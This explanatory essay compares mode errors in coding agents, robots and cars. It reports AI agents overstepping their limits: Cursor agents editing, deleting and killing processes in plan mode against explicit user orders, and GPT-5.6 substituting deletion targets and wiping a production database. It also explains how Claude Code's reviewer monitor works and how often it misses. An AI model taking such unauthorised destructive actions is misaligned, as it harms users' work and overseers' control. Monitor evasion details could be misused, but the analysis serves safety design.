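Most of Anthropic's protections apply when a user enters the mode. A user can switch to bypass permissions only if they enabled it when they launched the session, and on Linux and macOS Claude Code will not start in the mode with administrator rights, except inside a recognised sandbox. It also shows a warning that the user has to accept, but only the first time. A user can then save bypass permissions as the default, so that every later session starts without checks. They may have made that choice months earlier, and the status line is the only reminder that the mode is on.

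In December 2025, Willison (2025) recorded a similar loss with Claude Code, when a command to delete three project folders also included the user's home directory. Claude Code still runs a few checks in bypass mode. It now stops for approval when it recognises a command to delete the home directory or another critical folder. Anthropic warns that this check can miss some commands, and users can turn it off.

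### Agents that acted during planning

Plan mode is supposed to let the user review a proposal before anything changes. Two user complaints on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, describe sessions in which it did not. The users had the agents write most of the complaints' text, and neither thread contains a finding by Cursor about the cause.

*PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage* describes a user, running a version built in late November 2025, who left the desk during planning and returned to find that the agent had carried out a half-finished plan and created about 50 files. The user also complained of deleted and modified files, although the agent's attached analysis describes only new ones.

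According to that analysis, the agent received a message, marked as coming from the user, with an instruction to implement the plan. The user had not typed it, and the agent's best guess was that the planning software had generated it. Cursor replied that its team already knew about plans running without confirmation. It agreed that the user's absence ruled out an accidental click, which would make this an uncommanded change.

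*Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE* (2025) describes Claude Opus 4.5 working in Cursor on a test system spread over two machines. The model deleted about 70 log files that were part of the project's version history, and it kept killing processes after the user wrote "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". It also changed the second machine, although the user had restricted it to the first. The user reported that most of this damage happened in plan mode.

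The evidence about which mode was active is mixed. The agent wrote that the plan-mode restriction was visible in every response, but at the end of its account it described the session as "agent mode". Cursor asked the user to confirm that the plan-mode indicator had been on, and the thread closed without an answer. Cursor still called this a critical bug and distinguished it from the earlier case, in which the plan had started without confirmation. Here, the agent had apparently broken the read-only restriction while the mode stayed the same.

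### A mode that is only a request

The earlier Cursor report quotes the reminder that was supposed to keep the agent in plan mode. The reminder prohibited edits until the user explicitly asked for them, but also allowed the model to proceed if the user wanted the plan carried out. The model had to judge this from the conversation, and one message that the user had not written was enough to change its judgment.

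A user can be right about which mode a coding agent is in while the model acts as if it were in another. In a cockpit, the equipment follows the selected mode. The pilots near Strasbourg selected vertical speed without realizing it, and the autopilot controlled vertical speed.

Whether an agent can depart from its mode depends on what the surrounding software blocks. Only the model's compliance prevents actions that the software allows but the mode's instructions do not permit. If the software blocks every command that could change a file during planning, the agent cannot edit files even if it disregards its instructions. If plan mode is only a sentence in the prompt, the agent can still make every edit and deletion that the acting mode would allow.

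Claude Code's plan mode can be of either type. Normally the software blocks edits until the user approves the plan, and it sends most shell commands to the second model or the user for review. In a terminal session with bypass permissions available, however, the model still has an instruction to plan without editing, but any edit or shell command it attempts runs without a prompt, with exceptions such as critical deletions.

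Plan mode has no barrier to edits if bypass permissions is available, even when it is not switched on. A user might make bypass permissions available at launch in case it is needed later, then choose plan mode out of caution and get it without the barrier. Anthropic's documentation lists the same label, "plan mode on", for both versions. The label fails the test that Andre and Degani applied to the cruise control, since even an expert user could not tell from it whether the software would stop an edit.

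The operating system enforces Codex's read-only setting, so a command that tries to write a file fails regardless of why the model issued it. According to Vaughan, recent versions on Linux also block access when the sandbox cannot determine whether its rules allow it. The user can still approve an exception.

In auto mode, the second model treats restrictions that a user types into the conversation, such as "don't push", as a reason to block matching actions. It rereads them from the conversation at each check. But Claude Code condenses long conversations to save space, and a restriction can disappear if the condensed version leaves that message out. The user may then still remember a restriction that the software has lost, whereas in the simulator studies the operator lost track of the mode. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the software applies in every mode.

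### The right permissions and the wrong machine

An enforced mode does not help when the agent needs permission to delete something and then picks the wrong target. OpenAI documented such a case in the system card for GPT-5.6, its report on the model's behaviour and risks. 鹭羽 (2026) recounts in *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* that a user asked the agent to delete three remote virtual machines numbered 1, 2 and 3. The agent could not find them where the user had specified, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7. It ended the programs running on them and force-deleted their working copies of code before the user objected. It later acknowledged that one machine might have lost work not saved to the project's history.

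OpenAI says GPT-5.6 interpreted instructions more loosely than GPT-5.5 did and assumed it could substitute another target unless the user had ruled that out. System prompts that urge the model to be persistent make this worse, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. Such a prompt works as a mode because it changes what the agent does when it meets an obstacle, but it doesn't change the permission label.

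The software engineer Bruno Lemos reported a more damaging mix-up that July. He had asked GPT-5.6 for a small set of test data to try out an application on his own computer. The agent produced the data and ran its tests, but then began a cleanup that deleted his production database, which held the live data. 鹭羽 notes that Lemos had made a backup by hand an hour earlier. The account is based on Lemos's own posts and omits which permission mode he was using.

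Permission to delete was reasonable in both sessions, since one user had asked for a deletion and cleaning up after a test is routine. Permission modes mostly sort actions by type, and sometimes by folder. A database on another server is not in any local folder, and the status line looks the same whether the agent is connected to the test copy or the live one. Codex's default sandbox blocks all network access, so it would stop the agent's commands from reaching either database. A developer who allows network access so that the agent can use the test database may also give it access to the live one, unless they limit that access to named addresses.

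## How can a machine judge whether a commanded mode suits the situation?

A context check obtains facts that the mode's label leaves out, such as which database a coding agent is connected to or how close a robot is to the nearest table, and compares them with what the mode needs. Engineers have developed several ways to do this, mostly for robots and aircraft. The simplest compares a few measurements with fixed limits, and the most ambitious estimates what the operator meant to command. Most of these methods leave some doubt, so the designer also has to decide how much doubt justifies an interruption.

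### Fixed conditions on entering a mode

A guard is a condition that an engineer writes in advance and the software checks against measured values when a command arrives. The machine enters the commanded mode only if the condition is true. "At least Mach 1.4" is a guard for unlocking SpaceShipTwo's tail, and "wheels spinning" is one for raising the DC-8's spoilers. The G1's rule that debug mode can start only from damping or zero torque is a guard on the previous mode. For a coding agent, a guard could allow a deletion only if the connected database's address is on a list of test databases.

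The restaurant robot's guard has to check for clear floor everywhere the dance can take the machine. If the robot's arms reach 0.8 metres from its centre and the dance can carry it 1 metre from where it started, it needs 1.8 metres of clear floor on every side. A guard that checked only for an arm's length could allow a dance that hits the crockery. Guests also move, so the guard has to keep running during the dance. If they walk at 1.4 metres per second and the robot takes one second to stop, it needs another 1.4 metres of margin. The total of 3.2 metres is more floor than many restaurants have between tables.

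Guards are easy to test, and an operator can understand why one has blocked a command. They fail when a sensor is wrong or when the engineer has left out a condition. For a learned policy, the engineer may not have a complete list of conditions. Each condition added for safety also makes the guard more likely to block a suitable command. If a guard has ten conditions, and each wrongly fails 1% of the time independently of the others, the guard blocks 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, of suitable commands.

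### The states from which a skill can start

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, has a name for the complete set of suitable starting states. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, wanted such programs to choose among whole skills, such as opening a door, as well as single movements. They called a skill an option and defined it by three parts:

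- the initiation set *I*, which contains the states in which the option may start;
- the policy π, which selects actions while the option runs;
- the termination condition β, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state.

The option is available in state *s* only if *s* is in *I*. In one example from Sutton and colleagues, a robot has a handwritten policy for docking with its battery charger, and *I* contains the states in which the charger is within sight. The robot stops docking if it loses sight of the charger. They consider it natural to assume that an option may continue only in states where it could have started. A dancing robot that followed this rule would check throughout the routine that its state was still in *I*, and would stop if it drifted too close to a table.

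The charger's initiation set is just a guard, but for a trained policy, someone has to find out which states belong in the set. *Affordance as general value function* (2020) points out that the options framework does not specify what makes a good initiation set, so models based on it usually let every option start in any state. A remote whose dance button always works does the same for the dance mode.

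Researchers can instead estimate a skill's initiation set, the states from which it can start, from how often the skill succeeds. *Learning Abstract and Transferable Representations for Planning* (2022) replaces the yes-or-no test of whether a skill can run from a given state with the probability that it can, and *LISPR* (2020) trains predictors of success to serve as initiation sets. In *Experience-Guided Initiation Search for Learned Skills in Skill Composition*, Li, Zhao and Yu (2026) call a starting position reliable if the probability of completing the whole task from there is at least a chosen threshold.

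The researchers tested this in simulated kitchens, where a robot with a fixed, pretrained policy had to open a drawer and then either sort utensils or choose a measuring cup. They varied only the placement of the robot's base, by up to 25 centimetres and 30 degrees. Positions chosen from experience in other kitchens were unreliable in 7 of 12 new kitchens for the measuring cup and 11 of 12 for the utensils. When the researchers also required five successes in six fresh trials in the new kitchen, no unreliable position passed, but many kitchens were left with no approved position. In one comparison, only 1 of 12 kitchens had a reliable position that passed, and continuing the search raised this to 5.

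Even five successes in six trials is weak evidence, since a position that works half the time would succeed at least that often in about 11% of six-trial tests. A robot can try a drawer six times, but nobody would test the safety of a vigorous dance by running it six times beside diners. For dangerous modes, the failures have to come from simulation, so the estimated set can be no better than the simulator.

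Li and colleagues also found that 37.5% of the runs that opened the drawer in the measuring-cup task failed afterwards. A check that predicts only whether the next skill will succeed can therefore approve starting it even when doing so makes the skill after it fail.

### Orders that arrive in mid-stride

In the options framework, one skill normally ends before the next begins. Gigliotti, Maiorana and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Composition for Legged Robot Reinforcement Learning*, note that an external command, such as an operator's button press, can arrive in any state, and nothing ensures that this state is in the next skill's initiation set (the states from which the skill can start). One of their humanoids had learned to kick only from a standing start, and its movement visibly broke down when they switched it to the kick in mid-stride. They also describe a wheeled robot that can turn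 tightly at low speed but rolls over if it starts the same turn at cruising speed.

Most systems deal with this by first bringing the robot to rest, a state from which the new mode can start, and then carrying out the order. Stopping loses momentum, so the robot can't jump as far as it could from a run. Gigliotti and colleagues therefore trained a short connecting behaviour, which they call a bridge, to take a walking humanoid directly into a crouch from which it can jump. They have published videos but no success rates.

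Another solution is to enlarge the initiation set. *PingpongDuo* (2026) describes humanoids that play table tennis with separate policies for footwork and for hitting the ball. Each policy was trained starting from the postures and speeds in which the other had left the robot, so either could take over without the robot first returning to a standard pose.

Both approaches reduce the number of commands a robot has to refuse, but they prepare only the robot's body. A robot that moves smoothly from a greeting into a dance can still be too close to a table.

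### Regions of attraction

Control engineers have a stricter way to decide whether one controller may take over from another. A controller's region of attraction, or domain, is the set of states from which it will bring the system to its goal. Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek (1999), in *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors*, write *D*(Φ) for the domain of a controller Φ and *G*(Φ) for its goal. One controller prepares another if its goal lies inside the other's domain:

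*G*(Φ₁) ⊂ *D*(Φ₂).

An engineer works backwards from the final goal, first finding the controllers that prepare the last one, then the controllers that prepare those, and so on. While running, the machine uses the controller nearest the final goal among those whose domains contain the current state.

Their robot had to catch a thrown ball on a flat paddle, bounce it over a beam and bring it to rest. The robot could not switch directly from its juggling controller to the one that balances the ball on the paddle, because the ball was still bouncing too high. It first had to use a catching controller to reduce the bounce. This order follows from the definition, so nobody has to write a separate rule for it.

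The method can also account for obstacles. Burridge and colleagues excluded from each domain every state in which the ball touched the beam or would touch it after more bounces. If the robot can detect a table, a designer could likewise exclude every starting state from which the dance would reach it.

The true domains had complicated shapes, so the researchers used simulation to find simpler regions that the ball would not leave once inside. They then ran three sets of 60 trials:

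| Controllers and throws | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Only controllers with verified domains, careful throws | 49 |
| Extra controllers with larger, unverified domains, careful throws | 57 |
| More extra controllers, wild throws | 23 |

The unverified controllers improved the result because they saved balls that had strayed outside the verified regions. Those regions were smaller than the real ones, so enforcing them strictly would have ruled out balls that the robot could still save. Most failures with wild throws involved balls that landed too far away for the arm to reach in time.

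Ball-tracking errors caused a different problem. In the first set of trials, the software changed controllers 98 times because its estimate of the ball's position or speed was wrong, then changed back before the paddle hit the ball. The domain test worked correctly each time, but its input was wrong. These errors did little harm because the software kept repeating the test. A check that runs only once, when the operator presses the button, cannot correct such an error.

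### Keeping a backup within reach

Finding the domain of a complicated learned policy may be impossible. Run-time assurance avoids the problem by adding a monitor and a simpler backup controller around the policy. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that the main controller can be a neural network or a person, because the monitor checks only where its commands would take the machine.

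In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g over Arizona. The F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system did not have to determine why the aircraft was diving or what the pilot wanted.

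Such a monitor needs to distinguish states that are acceptable now from states that will stay acceptable. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, so it meets the constraint, but it is not in the safe set because no amount of braking can save it. A common design called Simplex tests the safe set before each step. In the formula from *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022), simplified slightly, the machine applies

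*u* = *u*(desired) if the predicted next state is in the safe set, and *u*(backup) otherwise.

For modes, this means a robot may start and continue a dance as long as the next step leaves it able to stop safely. Engineers have to verify the prediction, the safe set and the backup, but not the dancing policy. The guarantee fails if their model of the machine or its surroundings is wrong. A cautious safe set also causes unnecessary interruptions. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) observe in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that Simplex can allow the main controller only as much freedom as the backup's certified region permits. They construct that region while the machine runs, so that it fits the current context.

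Stopping is a difficult backup for a humanoid because the robot has to keep its balance while it stops. According to *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026), humanoids typically respond to an emergency stop with a fixed manoeuvre, without checking whether it can work from the current state. The paper's proposed system makes two learned estimates of whether the robot can stop upright, and switches to damping unless both indicate that it can. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a similar monitor, tested on a real G1, that can also intervene before anyone presses the emergency stop.

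Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, gave a humanoid two backups for use during a flip. One abandons the flip and tries to land on its feet, and the other protects the head and hands in a fall. For a policy *i* and state *s*, the software estimates

*V*ᵢ(*s*) is the probability that no part of the robot except its feet touches the ground within the next second if policy *i* runs from *s*.

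Fifty times a second, the system selects the most ambitious policy whose estimate is above a cutoff. Once it has switched to a less ambitious policy, it cannot switch back during the same flip. In simulated front flips with random disturbances, the G1's head hit the ground in 27.7% of attempts without the system and 1.6% with it. The share of successful flips fell from 62.1% to 59.6%, because the system interrupted some that would have worked. On a real humanoid from another manufacturer, the predictor correctly classified 13 side flips, five of which failed.

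Unlike a verified safe set, these learned estimates do not prove safety. They also concern only damage to the robot, which could protect its head in a fall and still land on a guest.

### States unlike the training data

A detector of unfamiliar states needs only the policy's training data, whereas predicting failure requires examples of failure. The detector scores how far the latest observation is from those in the training data and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a limit. In the simplest version, the score is the distance to the nearest stored observation. A one-class support vector machine instead draws a boundary around the data and treats everything outside it as unfamiliar.

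Such a detector might have stopped the H1 that thrashed on a crane, if its owner's explanation is right. But it would need to measure joint forces or foot contact, because joint angles alone might look the same as when the robot is standing normally.

Unfamiliar states are often harmless. *Learning Options from Demonstration using Skill Segmentation* (2020) reports fitting a one-class support vector machine to demonstrations of a simple task, in which a program moves between rooms on a grid, to learn the states from which a skill can start. The original skill could start anywhere in a room, but the learned set covered only the path between the doorways, where the demonstrations had gone. If used to check commands, this set would have blocked the skill everywhere else in the room, even though the skill worked there.

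The opposite error is more serious for the restaurant robot. Without a camera, the robot gets the same readings beside a table as on an open floor, so the detector finds nothing unusual. A camera would help only if the detector could tell a nearby table from other changes in the picture, such as a new carpet.

The choice of training data matters for any learned check. Ju and colleagues found that training their predictor on the states in which the robot would use it affected its decisions more than network type, memory length and sensors combined.

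### What did the operator mean?

All these methods compare the commanded mode with the state of the machine or its surroundings, so they miss slips that produce a command that suits the situation but is not the one the operator wanted. To catch these slips, the machine has to estimate what the operator intended.

*Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020) studied this problem with a sip-and-puff device, which people with severe motor impairments can use to steer a wheelchair by breathing through a straw. The device recognises hard and soft sips and hard and soft puffs. Two of these inputs moved a simulated robot forwards or backwards along one dimension, and the other two changed the mode by switching to a different dimension. A breath of the wrong strength or direction could therefore change the mode by accident.

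Let *a* be the action the user wants, *v* the input the user intends to give, and *u* the input the device records. The probability of each action, given the recorded input, is

P(*a* | *u*) ∝ P(*a*) × Σᵥ P(*u* | *v*) P(*v* | *a*).

P(*a*) is the probability that the user wants action *a* at this point in the task. P(*v* | *a*) is the probability that the user believes input *v* will produce that action, which accounts for users who misremember the controls. P(*u* | *v*) is the probability that the user produces input *u* when intending *v*, such as a hard puff instead of a soft one. The researchers measured P(*v* | *a*) for each participant by showing an action and asking for the matching input, and P(*u* | *v*) by naming an input and asking the participant to produce it.

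The software stepped in only when the most probable intention differed from the recorded input and the remaining uncertainty was low. In one version it blocked the input, and in the other it replaced the input with the one it inferred. Ten people completed 120 trials in each condition, with 50 seconds for each trial:

| Condition | Time per trial | Mode switches in successful trials |
|---|---|---|
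| No assistance | Middle | Up to three times the minimum |
| Blocking | Longest | Five, the minimum |
| Correcting | Shortest | Five, the minimum |

Correction also increased the success rate and reduced participants' reported workload. Blocking made the task longer, although according to the abstract both forms of assistance shortened it. After a block, people had to stop and work out the right input, whereas without assistance they could reach the right mode by switching twice in the wrong direction. Participants still felt more efficient with blocking than without assistance.

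In Gopinath and colleagues' study, the robot followed a set path and the software had the best sequence of mode switches, so P(*a*) was nearly certain. Most machines lack that advantage. A restaurant robot would have to guess P(*a*), and the guess can determine whether it judges a button press to be intentional. Suppose that a waiter who wants a greeting presses "crazy dance" by mistake 0.3% of the time, and almost always presses the right button when the dance is wanted. If 1 in 100 requests beside a table is for the dance, a press of that button is intentional with a probability of 77%. With the same error rate but only 1 in 1,000 requests for the dance, the probability falls to 25%.

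Estimating intentions does not help with a context mismatch. If the waiter wants the dance, even a perfect estimate would confirm the command, and the robot would still hit the table. Unlike blocking, correction can also start a mode that nobody commanded if the estimate is wrong.

### When doubt justifies an interruption

Suppose that a check produces a probability *p* that the command is unsuitable. Let *H* be the harm if an unsuitable command runs, and *C* the cost of interrupting the operator. Running the command costs *pH* on average, while interrupting costs *C*. The machine should therefore interrupt when

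*pH* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*H*.

This assumes that the interruption always prevents the harm. If the machine only asks a question, some operators will approve a mistaken command anyway. When asking prevents a fraction *q* of the harm, the condition becomes *p* > *C*/(*qH*). A refusal prevents more harm than a question but causes more disruption when the command was right.

For example, suppose that the harm would be a loss of 1,000 units. Asking a question loses 1 unit and prevents half the harm, and refusing loses 20 units and prevents all of it. The machine should run the command if *p* is below 0.2%, ask if *p* is between 0.2% and 3.8%, and refuse if *p* is higher.

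Interrupting an operator has drawbacks besides lost time. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) assigns a penalty to visible disagreement between a robot arm and the person steering it towards one of two bottles. The better bottle was worth 11 points and the other 10, and each step in which the robot visibly disagreed with the person subtracted 0.32 points. At those values, the extra point offsets about three steps of disagreement, so the robot should persist only with people who are likely to change their minds. The researchers chose these values rather than measuring them, but their experiment with 51 participants suggests that the penalty reflects a real effect, because people had less trust in a robot that always overrode them than in one that gave way to those who insisted.

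Unsuitable commands are usually rare, which makes even an accurate check wrong most of the times it interrupts. Take 10,000 commands, of which 1% are unsuitable, and a check that catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Suitable | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags, about 16%, are correct. If just 0.1% of commands were unsuitable, about 2% of the same check's flags would be correct.

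In this example, a flagged command has a 16% probability of being unsuitable, and a passed command about 0.05%. Under the decision rule, interrupting flagged commands is still worthwhile if the harm from an unsuitable command is more than about 6 times the harm done by an interruption. If it is more than about 1,900 times as great, even passed commands are too risky to run without asking the operator first.

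Suppose that an interruption costs a restaurant $1. If the worst outcome is $50 of spilled sauce, the robot should interrupt only when the check flags a command. If the worst outcome is a burn that would cost $50,000, each command that passes the check still carries an expected harm of about $27, so the check is not good enough to be the only protection.

### Moving the threshold with the harm

Most checks produce a score, and the designer chooses the cutoff above which the machine interrupts. A lower cutoff catches more unsuitable commands but also causes more false alarms. The next table shows the best cutoff for different levels of harm, again for 10,000 commands of which 100 are unsuitable. It assumes that the scores of suitable and unsuitable commands follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one cutoff gives the 95% and 5% rates from the earlier example.

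| Harm, as a multiple of the cost of interrupting | Interrupt when *p* exceeds | Unsuitable commands missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 13 | About 160 | 36% |
| 100 | 1% | 5 | 495 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | About 1,700 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 | About 4,000 | 2% |

When the harm rises from 100 to 10,000 times that of an interruption, the best cutoff produces eight times as many false alarms. The calculation assumes that every interruption is equally disruptive and that the operator answers each one with equal care, but an operator who faces 4,000 false alarms may stop reading them.

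The checks in the bottom rows are also hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a check misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 unsuitable commands, engineers would have to test it on about 3,000 such commands without a miss. Few organisations have recorded that many, and invented examples may be easier to recognise than real ones.

Designers often set the cutoff by limiting false alarms instead. Ju and colleagues allowed their system to interrupt at most 1% of the flips that would have stayed stable, so it abandoned a flip only when the estimated chance of staying off the ground fell to 20%. If that estimate were a true probability, the decision rule would justify waiting for an 80% risk only if a fall were no more than 1.25 times as bad as a lost flip. It may not be, however, and the robot can wait a little because it checks again a fiftieth of a second later. When the researchers raised the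 cutoff to 50%, the head hit the ground in only 1.1% of attempts, but more flips ended early.

A single limit on false alarms is reasonable for a robot doing one kind of flip in a laboratory. But a robot that can both wave and kick needs a separate cutoff for each mode, and the cutoff for a kick should be lower when a child is within reach.

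## How well do such checks work in practice?

Since at least 2015, carmakers have sold a simple context check that cuts a car's power when the driver floors the accelerator in front of an obstacle. Coding agents now use a more ambitious check, in which a second model reads each risky command and checks whether the user asked for it. There is data on how both perform in real use, though most of it comes from the companies that make them. For robots that take instructions in words, researchers are still working out how to test whether a policy can distinguish suitable commands from unsuitable ones.

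### The wrong pedal

Pressing the accelerator instead of the brake is a slip. Older drivers in Japan are eight times as likely to do this as other generations, according to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’*, and seven out of eight cases in British crash data involved automatic cars. Japan proposed an international rule in 2022. The result, UN Regulation 175, came into force on June 23, 2025, according to the United Nations treaty record.

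The check looks for a floored accelerator and a nearby obstacle at the same time. Neither is suspicious alone, since drivers floor the accelerator to join a motorway and stop a metre from a wall when they park. Hardly anyone does both at once on purpose, so the car needs only a pedal reading and a distance, not an estimate of what the driver meant.

In the regulation's test, the car stands with its brake on, 1.0 or 1.5 metres from an obstacle, and the tester presses the accelerator all the way down. According to *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準の概要*, a summary by Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), the car passes if it does not hit the obstacle, or if it hits it at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30% more slowly than it would have been travelling with no obstacle there. The car must also give a visual warning and show the driver when the system is off.

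A car that passes can still hit something. For example, a car accelerating from rest at 3 metres per second squared reaches √(2 × 3 × 1.5) = 3 metres per second, or 10.8 km/h, after 1.5 metres. A 30% reduction lowers this to 7.6 km/h, which is within the limit, and the impact then has 0.7², or 49%, of the original energy. This is a good result if the car hits a parked car, but a worse one if it hits a person standing in front of a wall.

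Japan will require the system in new models of automatic passenger cars from September 2028, and in imported ones a year later. A stricter version follows in 2030. It adds pedestrians to the obstacles, includes light trucks, and covers cars creeping forward with the brake released, according to MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準（R175-01）の概要*. A creeping car passes if it avoids the obstacle or reduces its acceleration by the moment of impact. South Korea plans its own requirement from 2029, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Mandatory Pedal Misoperation Prevention Devices for New Cars Starting in 2029*.

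These rules will take a long time to reach most drivers. In MLIT's *交通事故のない社会を目指した今後の車両安全のあり方について* (2026), a government advisory panel estimated that replacing every vehicle on Japan's roads would take about 17 years at the current rate of sales. The panel also reported that injury accidents from pedal errors have been falling, but it did not attribute the decline to the device alone.

### Seventy percent fewer accidents, or almost none

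The best measurement of the effect on accidents comes from a manufacturer, Toyota (2016), which examined about 2,500 insurance cases from some 63,000 cars of three models. Its obstacle-sensing system was fitted to 42% of the cars. Those cars had about 70% fewer pedal-error accidents in parking lots and about 40% fewer reversing accidents. Toyota found no clear difference in accidents while moving forward.

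These are large effects for such a simple check, but the survey has weaknesses. Toyota identified pedal errors from customers' own reports, and drivers may not know, or admit, which pedal they pressed. Nobody assigned the equipment at random, so the owners of equipped cars may have differed in age or in where they parked. Toyota also tested for statistical significance at the 90% level, while most researchers use 95%.

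Canadian officials viewed the regulation much less favourably. At a UN meeting, they presented 14 real collisions caused by pedal errors and noted that only a few would trigger a system that met Regulation 175's requirements, according to the meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. According to the site's summary of a later presentation by Transport Canada (2026), none would.

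Both findings could be right. Toyota measured its own product in parking lots, where obstacles are close and speeds are low. The Canadians compared real cases that sounded serious with the regulation's minimum requirements, which a manufacturer may exceed. The regulation's test covers obstacles up to 1.5 metres away, so it does not require the system to react when a car starts 10 metres from a wall. With the same acceleration as before, that car reaches the wall at about 28 km/h.

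Many drivers also make the error in ways that the test does not reproduce. In *Identifying Pedal Misapplication Behavior using Event Data Recorders*, Smith, Sherony and colleagues looked for pedal errors in the data that cars recorded just before crashes. Only a little over a quarter of the drivers who made the error pressed the accelerator to 99% or more, and over an eighth pressed both pedals at once. In more than half the cases, the collision was less than two seconds away. The study left out crashes that began from a full stop, where a hard press is often correct, so its drivers were mostly in moving cars. The original version of the regulation tests only stationary cars.

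MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置［走行中］シナリオの試験・評価方法の策定について* notes that pedal-error crashes in moving cars happen at both low and high speeds and appear to be costly. The Japanese ministry plans to add them to its public safety ratings in 2027 at the earliest. Extending the systems to moving cars will be difficult because at 50 km/h there is nearly always something ahead, and drivers have good reasons to accelerate hard.

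### What the check does when the driver is right

Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for these systems in ordinary driving to compare with Toyota's accident figures. When Japan submitted its *Proposal to start discussions on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (ACPE)* (2022), the French representative asked about false alarms, and the German representative pointed out that such a system could override the driver. Transport Canada proposed work on a false-alarm test for 2026.

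MLIT's *踏み間違い加速抑制システム* describes a Toyota device that acts at up to 10 km/h when an obstacle is within about 3 metres and the driver presses the accelerator past a set point. False alarms may occur when a driver accelerates hard close behind another car, for example on a hill or while turning right. The driver can switch the device off while the car is stopped, or regain power by holding the pedal down for at least five seconds.

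The five-second release suits a driver who wants to move. But someone who believes their foot is on the brake will probably press harder when the car fails to stop, and may hold the pedal down until the power returns. The device cuts the power without braking, so the driver still has to find the right pedal within those five seconds.

Carmakers use different sensors, from ultrasound to cameras and radar, and different speed ranges. Their stated performance is not comparable across makes, according to a list that GlobalAutoRegs summarised for a May 2026 meeting. No vehicle had been certified under the regulation by then. Toyota's 70% figure therefore applies to its 2015 and 2016 system, and may be too high or too low for cars built under Japan's mandate.

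### A reviewer that reads the commands but not the reasons

In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewer, which is the second model, must decide whether a shell command is dangerous and, if so, whether the user authorised it. It has no short list of conditions to check. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer never sees actions that Claude Code considers low-risk, such as reading files or editing them inside the project. For everything else, it receives the user's messages, the agent's commands, and rules on what to block and allow.

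Claude Code removes the agent's own messages and the output of earlier commands before the reviewer reads the session. An agent trying to delete something can usually produce a plausible reason, for example that the user implicitly approved it earlier, and the reviewer might accept that reason if it read it. The reviewer did worse on real cases of overreach when Anthropic left this material in. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, the reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

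If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a job with a particular number, a reviewer who cannot see the output cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. Anthropic's rules therefore treat everything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. In an incident on which Anthropic based one of its examples, the agent picked the job with the closest matching name, but that job could have belonged to someone else.

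Anthropic has since restored some context by giving the reviewer facts that the software collects directly. For example, the command "git reset --hard" discards uncommitted work, meaning edits that the user has not yet saved to the project's history. The same command can therefore be harmless or destroy a day's work, depending on whether the project has such edits. Anthropic explained in August 2026 that the reviewer now receives the project's current status before commands of this kind. It also receives information on whether an upload's destination is public or private.

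These additions follow the lesson of the Patriot shootdown, that a check needs information independent of the error it is meant to catch. A status report from the version-control software does not depend on the agent's understanding of the project. Some evidence suggests that such context helps. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tested the reviewer on artificial dangerous actions inserted into real sessions. The reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, mainly by supplying more context. Apollo designed the actions to get past the reviewer, so neither figure is a miss rate for ordinary use.

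### Fewer false alarms, more misses

The reviewer works in two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, without reasoning, and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the model looks at the same material again, reasons step by step, and makes the final decision.

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for both stages. It measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted:

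| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first has flagged, so it can cancel false alarms but can't catch overreaching actions that the first missed. It cancelled about 95% of the false alarms, but it also released about 11% of the overreaching actions that the first stage had correctly stopped.

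Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how rare dangerous actions are and how much harm they do. If 1 in 1,000 reviewed actions is dangerous, then over 100,000 actions the second stage would prevent about 8,100 wrong blocks and let through about 10 more dangerous actions. The second stage is worth having if a missed action does less than about 780 times the harm of a wrong block. A wrong block does little harm here, because the agent usually finds another way to do the job, but losing a production database could easily do more than 780 times as much harm. Anthropic itself advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

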